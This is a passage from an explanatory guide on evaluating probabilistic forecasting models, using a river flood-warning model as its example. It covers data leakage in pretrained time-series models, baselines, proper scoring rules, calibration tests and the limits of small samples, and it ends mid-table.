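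The count has since grown to 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies in Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024. One entry, a review of software engineering, found leakage across time in 11 of 58 studies. Publication in a leading journal does not rule out leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in it. In 2024 a team of 19 researchers responded to such failures by recommending 32 practices, as Lyon (2024) reports in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*.

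### Forecasting models trained on public data

A town could use a time-series foundation model instead of training its own. Developers train such a model on a large collection of records from many fields, and it can then forecast a new series without further training. Even if the town runs its backtest in strict chronological order, the test could still have a leak, because the developers may have trained the model on the test records.

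Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Teams often test models on data that other teams use for training, and copies of the same data circulate under different names. For example, the Elecdemand dataset is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with every value divided by 1,000.

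Such copies are hard to find by comparing files, and a low error doesn't prove that a model trained on the data, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that hasn't seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, propose training the model a little further on the suspect dataset. If its error falls unusually fast while its internal weights barely change, it probably trained on that dataset before. They also compared the models' documented training sources with a pool of 137 datasets. The overlap varied widely between models, from 12 datasets for TimesFM 2.0 to 132 for the first version of Moirai. The pool deliberately includes collections meant for training, so these numbers don't measure how contaminated an ordinary benchmark is.

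A model can also benefit from training on related records that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which the model never trained on metro data. Its average error in forecasting metro use was 248 when the training data for buses, trains and roads ran through the test period, and 439 when those data stopped before it. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this is close to a worst case. In Meyer and colleagues' own test, on the stock market crash of 2020, the gain was smaller. The average error was about 190 instead of 217 during the crash, with almost no difference afterward. For the river, training on a neighboring valley's gauge records from the same storm could have a similar effect.

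Meyer and colleagues conclude that every test observation must be later than all the training data of every model compared. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) built such a test in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, comparing 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on data from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model. The pretrained methods' largest advantage over classical methods, a 28% lower error, was on weekly Wikipedia page views. Wikipedia page views also make up most of TimesFM's training data.

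Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether this was a coincidence by ranking the six pretrained models against one another on the same series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on other data. The effect is modest and rests on one training collection, and they present it as an association. Still, it suggests that using a later test period removes memorized answers but not familiarity with the kind of data. Familiarity is not a problem in itself, since a model trained on thousands of rivers may forecast the town's river better both in the test and in use. But good results on web traffic are not evidence that a model will forecast rivers well.

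Forecasting systems built on language models can have access to later information in other ways. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank and need not infer that inflation is about to rise, because its training text may include commentary from 2022. Paleka and colleagues warn that training data may include text from after the stated cutoff, and that the model's release date is the safer boundary. Web search can also reveal later information, even with a date limit, because pages change without a new publication date and today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. The choice of questions can reveal answers as well. If a tester in 2025 uses only questions with known answers and asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known before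 2026.

### What the test data must cover

For the town, the test data should cover the conditions in the claim: October to March in several years, floods from storms and from snowmelt, and forecasts issued the evening before. A model can score well on forecasts one hour ahead and still predict the next day poorly, because a river's level usually changes little in an hour. Ordinary days should appear in their true proportion, or the measured rate of false warnings will be wrong. Developers who want more extremes can add a set of historic floods and report those results separately.

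Existing benchmarks rarely match such a list, and the choice of datasets can determine which model ranks first. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roque and others in which 46% of the models could be made to look best by choosing the right four datasets.

Average scores can mislead when a model's performance varies widely across the data. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, one Danish hydropower series was almost always zero, so their relative error measure divided by a number close to zero. That series raised two models' average error over 47 series to the order of a million, although their typical performance was unremarkable, and the researchers excluded the series. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models forecast live public data before the outcomes existed. Moirai 2.0 had the best overall rank for its predictive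 distributions but did poorly on weather, air quality and ocean data, so its overall rank would have been a poor reason for a flood agency to choose it.

Wen and colleagues also found that the live ranking differed sharply from those of three fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2, first on all three, fell toward the bottom of the live ranking. This is a reason for caution about relying on published rankings, but the size of the reversal is uncertain because the live test used different datasets as well as later dates, and Chronos-2 led the paper's own weekly rankings in some weeks.

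In one of their examples, the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly just after the forecasts began, and all the highlighted models reacted too slowly and forecast too much water. A similar delay on a rising river would mean late flood warnings, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

Cleaned data make a model look better than it is because they leave out the conditions in which it struggles. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that their weather data come from reanalysis, a reconstruction that combines observations with a weather model, and are smoother than instrument readings. Wen and colleagues collected 17 datasets but reported results only for the ten without gaps, which made the comparison tidier. An operational service can't drop its unreliable sensors. River readings may also be missing on the worst days, since a large flood can carry the gauge away. The tester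 should keep those days in the test and use other evidence, such as high-water marks, to establish the peak. Faults in live data need a separate trial because archives seldom record them fully.

### Baselines

To show that the model adds anything, the river test needs three baselines:

- Persistence forecasts that tomorrow's peak will be the same as the latest level. Past overnight changes turn it into a predictive distribution: if the river rose by more than half a meter on 5% of past nights, persistence gives a 5% chance of such a rise tonight.
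- Climatology gives the long-run distribution for the time of year, for instance all the January peaks of the past 30 years.
- The system now in use might be a hydrologist's judgment or a rule about rainfall.

Persistence is usually hard to beat a few hours ahead, because river levels tend to change gradually, and climatology is harder to beat weeks ahead. For the town's decision, the most important comparison is with the present system. Its forecasts must come from the archive, since a hydrologist who reviews an old case today knows how it ended. Where no archive exists, the developers can at least apply the written warning rule to the inputs available at 6 p.m. All the methods must forecast the same days from the same issue time, and the developers should tune the simple methods as carefully as their own.

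Simple methods sometimes do about as well as pretrained models. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, the pretrained models performed best on five of seven groups of data. Theta, a statistical method published in 2000, ranked first on electricity data, though its lead over the best pretrained models was small enough to be due to chance. On exchange rates, there was no significant difference between any of the 13 methods, including one that repeated the value from a week earlier.

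The comparison should include the uncertainty as well as the central forecast. Averaged over the seven groups, the pretrained models' 80% intervals contained only 71% to 75% of outcomes, while Theta's contained 89%. A town that replaced Theta with a pretrained model whose central forecasts were more accurate could therefore get intervals that understate the danger.

### What a clean backtest establishes

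If the developers have prevented data leakage and chosen the data well, a backtest shows how the model would have forecast on those days and whether a simpler method would have done as well. If the model did better, that is good evidence that it can improve forecasts on this river under similar conditions. The strength of that evidence depends on how many separate storms the test covers, not how many days.

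A backtest can't represent conditions missing from the record, such as an ice jam or a new dam, and it can't show how the officer would have used the forecasts. It also can't remove the developers' hindsight. A developer who remembers that melting snow caused the flood three winters ago will give the model a snow input and then test it on that winter.

Using data from after a model's release reduces this problem but does not end it. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for Nordic electricity, uses only hours after the models' release in its main test. But the researchers produced those forecasts when the outcomes were already known, so they do not call the test a live evaluation. They also keep a separate log, in which a scheduled job issues each 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still to come.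 The river model's developers could start such a log now with little effort, and by spring they would have a winter of forecasts that no one could have adjusted to fit the floods.

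## Scoring the forecasts and setting a pass mark

A backtest of the river model produces 100 pairs, each with a predictive distribution and the peak that followed. A single pair shows very little. If the model gave water above 3.4 meters a 5% chance and the river reached 3.6, the model may have been wrong, or that day may have been one of the five in a hundred when such a peak should occur. Testers can judge the probabilities only over many days, so they need a common scale for days with very different forecasts.

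### Where the peaks fall in their forecasts

The probability integral transform (PIT) provides such a scale. It is the probability that the model gave to a peak no higher than the one observed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, write it as p = F(x), where x is the outcome and F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If a forecast puts 50% of its probability below 2.6 meters and 95% below 3.4 meters, a peak of 2.6 meters has a PIT value of 0.5 and one of 3.4 meters has a value of 0.95.

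If the model is calibrated, a tenth of the peaks should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. A histogram of the PIT values should therefore be roughly flat, and departures from flatness suggest what is wrong:

| Shape of the histogram | Where the peaks fell | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| U | Too often near both ends | Distributions too narrow |
| Hump | Too often near the middle | Distributions too wide |
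| Slope rising to the right | Too often in the upper half | Forecasts too low |
| Slope falling to the right | Too often in the lower half | Forecasts too high |

The same histogram also shows coverage. With 20 bins, the middle 18 hold the days on which the peak fell inside its 90% interval. For the river model they hold 84 days, so the two outer bins hold 16 days instead of the expected ten. If each outer bin held eight days, the histogram would be U-shaped, which would suggest overconfidence. If all 16 days were in the top bin, it would mean that the model underestimates high water.

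A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster passes each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are too high, another's are too low and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is faulty, but the faults offset one another, so the histogram looks flat.

### Scores that take account of width

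Forecasts that tell us nothing about the river can easily achieve 90% coverage. The river never comes near 20 meters, so a forecaster could issue an interval of 0 to 20 meters on nine days and 20 to 21 meters on the tenth, and coverage would be exactly 90%.

The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give the formula. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α, the score is

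(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

The second term is zero when the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty factor is 20. If the model forecasts 3.0 to 4.0 meters and the river peaks at 4.3, the score is

1.0 + 20 × 0.3 = 7.0.

A wider interval of 2.8 to 4.5 meters would have scored 1.7 that day. On a day with a peak of 3.5 meters, the narrower interval would have scored 1.0 and the wider one still 1.7. The forecaster with the absurd intervals would average about 53 if the river peaked at 2.5 meters on the tenth day.

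The factor of 20 makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they really believe. Raising the upper end of the interval by one centimeter adds one centimeter to the score every day and subtracts 20 on each day when the river rises beyond it. These two effects balance when the river does so on one day in 20. The expected score is therefore lowest when the upper end is where the forecaster believes the chance of a higher peak is 5%.

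The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to the whole predictive distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

At each level x, F(x) is the forecast probability that the river will peak at or below x. The other term is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The score squares the difference and adds up the results over all levels. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance each to 3.0 and 4.0 meters, and the river peaks at 4.3. Between 3.0 and 4.0 the difference is 0.5, and between 4.0 and 4.3 it is 1, so the score is

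0.5² × 1.0 + 1² × 0.3 = 0.55 meters.

A forecast of exactly 3.5 meters would have scored 0.8, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error.

In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, Gneiting and colleagues compared several forecasters whose PIT histograms were essentially flat. One was an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and another was a climatological forecaster that always issued the long-run distribution.

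| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

Coverage can't separate the three, but width and CRPS do.

If a forecasting service has stored only a few intervals, testers can average the interval scores at several levels together with the error of the median. This weighted interval score approximates the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues describe it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of pandemic forecasts from many teams. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a version with three intervals to score AI forecasters. The paper compares systems only within the same question because the score is in the units of the outcome, and averaging scores in meters with scores in dollars would be meaningless.

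The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the value that occurred. If that probability was zero, the score is infinitely bad, whereas the CRPS stays finite. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, such as forecasts of hospital beds needed, centered on 60 and 80 when the outcome was 190. The first was more spread out and gave 190 slightly more probability, so it gets the better logarithmic score, but the second gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer. They consider closeness more useful to someone preparing beds, but add that the harsher logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided forecast would have serious consequences. Flood forecasting may well be such a case.

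Testers should use a proper score without modifying it, since even small changes can make it improper. The organizers of a US influenza forecasting contest cut off the logarithmic score at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, and Bracher and colleagues note that this made it improper. Testers should also check whether higher or lower scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), an influential 2007 paper treated higher scores as better, while most recent work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better.

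A score is most useful for comparing the model with the baselines. The usual test, Diebold–Mariano, checks whether the average difference between their daily scores is larger than chance would explain. But a good score doesn't guarantee calibration. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* compares two ways of building intervals around economic forecasts. Their interval scores were mostly similar, but one method's coverage was often well below the stated rate. A town that relies on the stated probabilities therefore needs to check their calibration separately.

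### Valentin's four steps

Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that approval for use can't depend on someone's opinion that "the number looks good". It needs a test with a pass or fail result and a known rate of false failures. The paper divides the design of such a test into four choices:

1. The data model is the form of the forecasts, such as a full distribution, a set of intervals or a cloud of simulated outcomes. The river model gives a distribution, but the count of 84 days uses only its 90% interval.
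2. The metric measures the mismatch between forecasts and outcomes. It can be coverage at one or more levels, or the departure of the PIT values from flatness.
3. The hypothesis is the statement that the data could contradict. A two-sided hypothesis is that coverage equals 90%, so a model can fail for being too cautious. A one-sided hypothesis is that coverage is at least 90%, so only overconfidence counts against the model.
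4. The test turns the measurement into a verdict. Testers commonly fail the model if a result at least as bad would have a probability below 5% under the hypothesis. Other tests allow a running check as forecasts arrive.

The hypothesis can also include a tolerance, a small shortfall that the users have agreed to accept. Valentin gives typical values of one to five percentage points. Without a tolerance, almost any model will fail a large enough test, because no model is perfectly calibrated and a large test can detect even trivial errors. The tolerance should reflect how large an error would matter to the officer, not how well the model performs.

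For the river, the plainest version is a one-sided test of 90% coverage with no tolerance. If each day independently has a 90% chance of being covered, the probability of 84 or fewer covered days is

Σ (100 choose k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.040, summed over k from 0 to 84.

This is below 5%, so the model fails. However, river days come in spells and are not independent, so the evidence against the model is weaker than it would be if they were.

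### One result, several verdicts

Other reasonable tests of the same 84 days give different results:

| Test at the 5% level | Calculation | Verdict at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, no tolerance | Probability 0.040 | Fail |
| Two-sided, no tolerance | Probability about 0.08 | Pass |
| One-sided, two levels tested | 0.040 against a limit of 0.025 | Pass |
| One-sided, tolerance of two points | Probability 0.14 if true coverage is 88% | Pass |
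| Measured coverage within two points of 90% | 84% against a limit of 88% | Fail |
| One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov band | 84% against a limit of 77.8% | Pass |

The limit of 0.025 comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of levels tested. Each extra level gives a good model another chance to fail by bad luck, and the correction compensates for this. Valentin's paper contains the two-point tolerance both with and without an added allowance for chance, and the difference reverses the verdict here.

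The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks all levels at once. It starts by folding each PIT value u around the middle:

v = |2u − 1|.

The result is the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the peak. A peak at a PIT value of 0.95 or 0.05 gives v = 0.9, since it lies exactly at the edge of the 90% interval. The share of days with v at or below 0.9 is therefore the coverage of the 90% intervals, and the same holds at every other level. The one-sided test fails the model if coverage at any level falls short by more than

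√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 100)) ≈ 0.122.

At the 90% level, coverage can be as low as 77.8%. The overall verdict on the model also depends on its results at the other levels, which cannot be worked out from the count of 84.

Valentin recommends this test because it accounts for the overlap between levels, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. Its weakness is that the margin is the same at every level, although chance variation is smaller for wide intervals. A model with true coverage of 90% would cover 78 or fewer of 100 independent days only about three times in 10,000, yet a count of 78 would still fall within the band. The test is therefore least strict for wide intervals, which matter most for safety.

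Valentin's example has the same pattern. A simple model forecast the next day's high temperature at one weather station on each day of 2016 (365 forecasts, although 2016 had 366 days). When tested separately at 18 levels with one-sided tests, the model failed because it fell short at several of the higher levels, but it passed the one-sided folded test. With a tolerance of two points it also passed the separate tests, and Valentin regards the miscalibration as harmless in practice. That may be right for temperatures, but someone who acts on the tails of a distribution would want to look at the levels where the model fell short before agreeing.

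The choice of test can determine whether a model passes, so the dated document must specify the levels, the hypothesis, the tolerance and the test, as well as the pass mark.

It should also state what a pass means. In all of these tests except the fixed limit of 88%, the model passes unless there is strong evidence against it, so a small test is easy to pass. With ten days instead of 100, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin grows to 0.39, and a model whose 90% intervals contained only six of ten peaks would pass at that level. The town can instead require strong evidence that the model is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 85%, the intervals would have to contain at least 92 of 100 independent peaks, and the river model is well short of that.

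Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, criticize a common calibration test in medicine because its p-value doesn't show the type or extent of the error. The same objection applies to any bare pass or fail, though Valentin has good reasons for wanting a single verdict. The test report should therefore give the council the size and direction of any shortfall alongside the verdict.

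### Bias toward low water

Folding the PIT values discards the difference between peaks that were too high and too low. Valentin acknowledges that the one-sided test therefore effectively cannot detect bias, but considers this an advantage because a model can be wrong on average and still have wide enough intervals. The temperature model was slightly biased. A two-sided test on the unfolded values rejected it (p = 0.001), while the folded test accepted it. According to Valentin, a forecasting scientist could legitimately send the model back for retraining while a safety engineer cited the folded result as evidence that it was fit for use.

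The coverage test is likely to miss only fairly small biases, but these can be serious. Suppose the river model's distributions are bell curves of the right width, with centers half a standard deviation too low. Its 90% intervals would contain about 86% of peaks, which is well within the band for 100 days, but the river would rise above the upper end on about 13% of days instead of 5%. If the centers were a full standard deviation too low, coverage would fall to about 74% and the test would probably detect the bias.

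Whether this suits a safety use depends on whether errors in both directions are equally dangerous. The total share of outcomes outside the interval may be what matters for a machine part that must be neither too long nor too short, but it is the wrong measure for a flood warning, because a river that stays lower than forecast harms nobody directly. The flood probability exceeds the town's 5% threshold exactly when the upper end of the 90% interval lies above the flood level, so an upper end that is too low leads directly to missed warnings.

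The town should therefore test separately whether at most 5% of peaks rise above the upper end. If eight of the 16 misses were above it and eight were below the lower end, the model would pass, since eight or more would occur above by chance about 13% of the time. If all 16 were above, the model would fail, since that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Coverage is 84% in both cases, but the developers can easily check which one applies in their daily records.

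When a model fails for overconfidence, Valentin suggests widening all its distributions until it passes. This makes users more cautious, but it also makes the forecasts vaguer and gives the town more false warnings. If the fault is a bias, correcting the center of the distributions makes more sense.

### Averages that hide a dangerous group

Suppose another model's 90% intervals contain exactly 90 of 100 peaks. The developers then divide the days by the rainfall forecast at 6 p.m.:

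| Days | Number | Peaks inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little rain forecast | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Heavy rain forecast | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The intervals are too wide on quiet days and far too narrow on the days that can bring a flood. The model would easily pass a one-sided test on all 100 days. But if true coverage on the 20 wet days were 90%, the probability of covering 12 or fewer peaks would be about 0.0004.

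Marginal calibration is calibration over all cases together, and conditional calibration is calibration given particular inputs or forecasts. No test can check every possible condition, so the testers must name in advance the groups that matter, such as storm days and snowmelt days.

Valentin also recommends sorting the days into groups by the model's predicted uncertainty and testing each group separately, which requires no knowledge of rivers. This check catches a model that is overconfident when its predicted uncertainty is low and too cautious when it is high, even if the two errors cancel out in the average. Valentin considers this the worst failure for safety, because the model is least reliable when it appears most certain. The temperature model passed the check in three groups of about 122 days each, with a two-point tolerance.

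Sorting days by predicted uncertainty won't catch every problem. If the model gives snowmelt days and storm days intervals of the same width, they fall into the same group, which can hide errors on the snowmelt days. Smaller groups also weaken the tests. Splitting 100 days into three equal groups leaves about 33 days in each, and Valentin notes that even 122 days give limited statistical power.

The flood probabilities need their own check. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration for such probabilities:

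- Mean calibration requires the average predicted probability to match the overall rate. With two floods in 100 days, the model's flood probabilities should average about 2%.
- Weak calibration also requires that the probabilities are not generally too extreme or too moderate. Testers check this with the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that high probabilities are too high and low ones too low.
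- Moderate calibration requires each stated probability to match the observed frequency.
- Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian.

The town needs moderate calibration around 5%, where the officer makes the decision. A medical example shows how poor calibration can change decisions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that used data from two million British patients to test two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. With treatment offered above a predicted risk of 20%, that model would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

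Assessing moderate calibration precisely would take far more data than the river can provide. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, but say the right number needs more research. At two floods per 100 days, 200 floods would take about 55 winters. They consider it defensible to check only weak calibration in small datasets, but with two floods even the calibration slope would be very uncertain.

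### The forecaster's dilemma

The table groups days by the rainfall forecast, which the officer has at 6 p.m. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why it is a mistake to group them by what the river did and score the model only on the floods, even though those are the days people care about.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. The unconditional forecaster issued the long-run distribution every time. The extremist had the same information as the perfect forecaster but deliberately added a large constant to every forecast. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better:

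| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist did by far the worst over all outcomes but came first on the extreme ones, because unusually high outcomes are partly due to chance, which even a perfect forecaster can't foresee. In this simulation, when the outcome was 2, the perfect forecaster's central forecast averaged only about 0.67. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point that when cases are sorted by outcome, calibrated forecasts of extreme events will look too low, and forecasters who expect such a review have an incentive to exaggerate. The problem is smaller where outcomes are highly predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster still came first on the extremes when chance played only a small part.

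It also occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best CRPS over all quarters lost its lead when they scored only the most extreme tenth or so. For those quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

The town's own claim has this weakness because it covers only flood days. A model that warned every night would satisfy it unless the town also limited false warnings. A council that reviews the model only after a flood makes the same mistake, because it will tend to favor whichever forecaster predicted the most water.

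Threshold-weighted scores let testers focus on extremes without this distortion. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts every day, but adds up the squared differences only over the levels of interest, such as those above the flood level. Suppose the flood level is 3.5 meters and both floods in the 100 days peaked at 4.0 meters. One forecaster gives a 2% chance of a 4.0-meter peak every night and puts the other 98% below 3.5 meters. Another gives a 100% chance of a 4.0-meter peak every night.

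| Day | 2% every night | 100% every night |
|---|---|---|
| Each flood day | 0.98² × 0.5 ≈ 0.48 | 0 |
| Each other day | 0.02² × 0.5 = 0.0002 | 1² × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Total for 100 days | about 0.98 | 49 |

The alarmist scores perfectly when only the floods are counted. It does 50 times worse over all the days, because its false alarms on quiet days then count too. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the weighted score again ranked the extremist last, at 0.575, but barely separated the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019).

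Lerch and colleagues also found that, in their simulations, tests based on weighted scores were not consistently better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. Weighted scores can favor the wrong model when few outcomes lie above the threshold. In one experiment with 100 observations, one of the two forecasts understated how often extreme values occurred, yet the weighted CRPS increasingly favored it as the threshold rose. If no outcome lies above the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each model gave to outcomes above it, and the model that gave them the least probability scores best.

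The river's record contains only two floods, so a threshold at the flood level relies on very little data. A threshold above the highest recorded peak would give the best score to the model that most underestimated a record flood. The developers could set the threshold lower, at a level the river passed on perhaps 20 of the 100 days, and report the result next to the ordinary CRPS. This would test how well the model forecasts high water in general. It would support a claim about floods only if the model's errors at that level resemble its errors at the flood level, and a hydrologist would have to justify that assumption on other grounds.

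## How much a small test can show

Two floods are too few to show that the river model forecasts floods well, but they could have shown that it doesn't. If the model warned before at least nine floods in ten, as the town's claim requires, it would miss two independent floods in a row at most one time in 100, so two misses would have been strong evidence against the claim. Two successes are much weaker evidence for it, because even a poor model will sometimes warn before both floods.

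Small tests are also good at exposing gross miscalibration, but they often miss milder miscalibration. Suppose the developers had only 20 independent days and failed the model if its 90% intervals missed five or more peaks. A calibrated model would fail about 4% of the time, and a model whose intervals contain only 60% of peaks would fail 95% of the time. But a model whose intervals contain 85% of peaks would fail only 17% of the time.

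A small test can also compare two models, provided that both forecast the same days. Suppose each model's daily CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.30 meters, mostly because some days are harder to forecast than others, and the new model's average is 0.04 meters better than that of persistence. If the developers had tested the two models on separate sets of 100 independent days, the standard error of the difference would be

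√(0.30²/100 + 0.30²/100) ≈ 0.042 meters,

which is as large as the difference itself. On the same days, a difficult storm worsens both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' scores, the daily differences have a standard deviation of only

√(2 × 0.30² × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.13 meters.

The standard error of their average is then 0.013 meters, so the new model's advantage is three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test does this calculation and allows for correlation between nearby days. Such a result shows that one model beats the other under the test conditions, though both may still be too poor to use.

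### Correcting the river result for dependence

The plain test of the river model's coverage, which gave a probability of 0.040, treated the 100 days as independent, although one wet spell can cause several misses in a row. Suppose misses on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5. If the model's true coverage is 90%, a miss then follows a miss 55% of the time but follows a covered day only 5% of the time.

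If the correlation halves with each further day of separation, the variance of the measured coverage grows by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data at hand. For a correlation ρ that decays geometrically, it is

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 100 × 0.5/1.5 ≈ 33.

The standard error of coverage is therefore √(0.9 × 0.1/33.3) ≈ 0.052 instead of 0.030, and the shortfall is

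(0.90 − 0.84)/0.052 ≈ 1.15 standard errors.

A calibrated model would fall short by at least this much about one time in eight, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The advantage over persistence also shrinks, from 3.0 to 1.7 standard errors, if the daily differences in that comparison have the same correlation.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. The developers can estimate it from their own sequence of hits and misses, but only roughly, because there are just 16 misses. The verdict doesn't depend on the exact value, since by the same approximation any correlation above about 0.2 makes the shortfall insignificant. The dated document should also state how the testers will allow for dependence.

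Forecasting every hour would produce 2,400 forecasts from the same 100 days but add hardly any information, because the number of separate wet spells would stay the same. Only a longer record or records from other rivers would add much.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

With an effective sample of 33 days, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true coverage runs from about 72% to 96%. The corrected result therefore doesn't establish that the model is calibrated, because it is compatible both with a well-calibrated model and with one whose intervals miss more than twice as often as they should.

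The test was unlikely to settle the matter, because a model with true coverage of 80%, which misses twice as often as the claimed 90% coverage implies, would still pass about two times in five. The developers would need about 250 independent days to detect a model with true coverage of 85% four times in five. At the assumed correlation, that means about 760 consecutive days, or a little over four winters.

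The same problem affects event probabilities. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Across the tests, the calibration curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. A single test of that size could, by chance, make a perfectly calibrated model look dangerously miscalibrated or fail to reveal dangerous miscalibration in another model.

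### Two floods, 59 floods and the rule of three

The 98 days without a flood provide no information about missed floods, so the test has a sample size of two for the claim that matters most to the town.

If the model catches each flood independently with probability p, it catches n floods in a row with probability pⁿ. The lowest detection rate compatible with the data, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. For two floods,

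p² = 0.05, so p = √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

A perfect record on two floods therefore doesn't rule out a model that misses almost four floods in five. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, the run of successes must be long enough that a 95% model would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

That takes 59 floods without a miss. The table shows how many floods other detection rates require, and how long it would take to observe them at two floods per 100 winter days.

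| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Floods in a row without a miss | Winters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 14 | 4 |
| 90% | 29 | 8 |
| 95% | 59 | 16 |
| 99% | 299 | 82 |

There is a handy approximation for rare failures. If a system fails with probability q on each trial, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

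q ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. A system with no failures in 300 trials therefore probably fails less than 1% of the time. The rule overstates the limit in very small samples. If a model misses neither of two floods, the rule gives an impossible upper limit of 150% on its miss rate, whereas the exact limit is 78%.

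These numbers apply only if the model catches every flood. If it misses one, the town needs to test it on 93 floods instead of 59 to support the same claim. Even a model that catches 99% of floods has about a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59, so the pass mark should allow for a few misses if the town can wait for the larger sample. The floods must also come from separate storms.

### A medical model with 34 events

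Researchers face the same difficulty with real models. Doctors may use a CT scan to guide a needle into the lung and take a tissue sample. Air sometimes leaks into the chest afterwards, and some patients then need a drain. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates the risk of needing a drain before the needle goes in. The researchers developed it on 2,092 patients at one hospital, 127 of whom needed a drain, then applied it unchanged to 400 patients at a second hospital, 34 of whom needed one.

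The table shows the results at the second hospital and how many patients the researchers calculated they would have needed for a precise answer. The area under the curve (AUC), also called the C-statistic, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who needed a drain than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Measure | Ideal value | Result | 95% confidence interval | Patients needed |
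|---|---|---|---|---|
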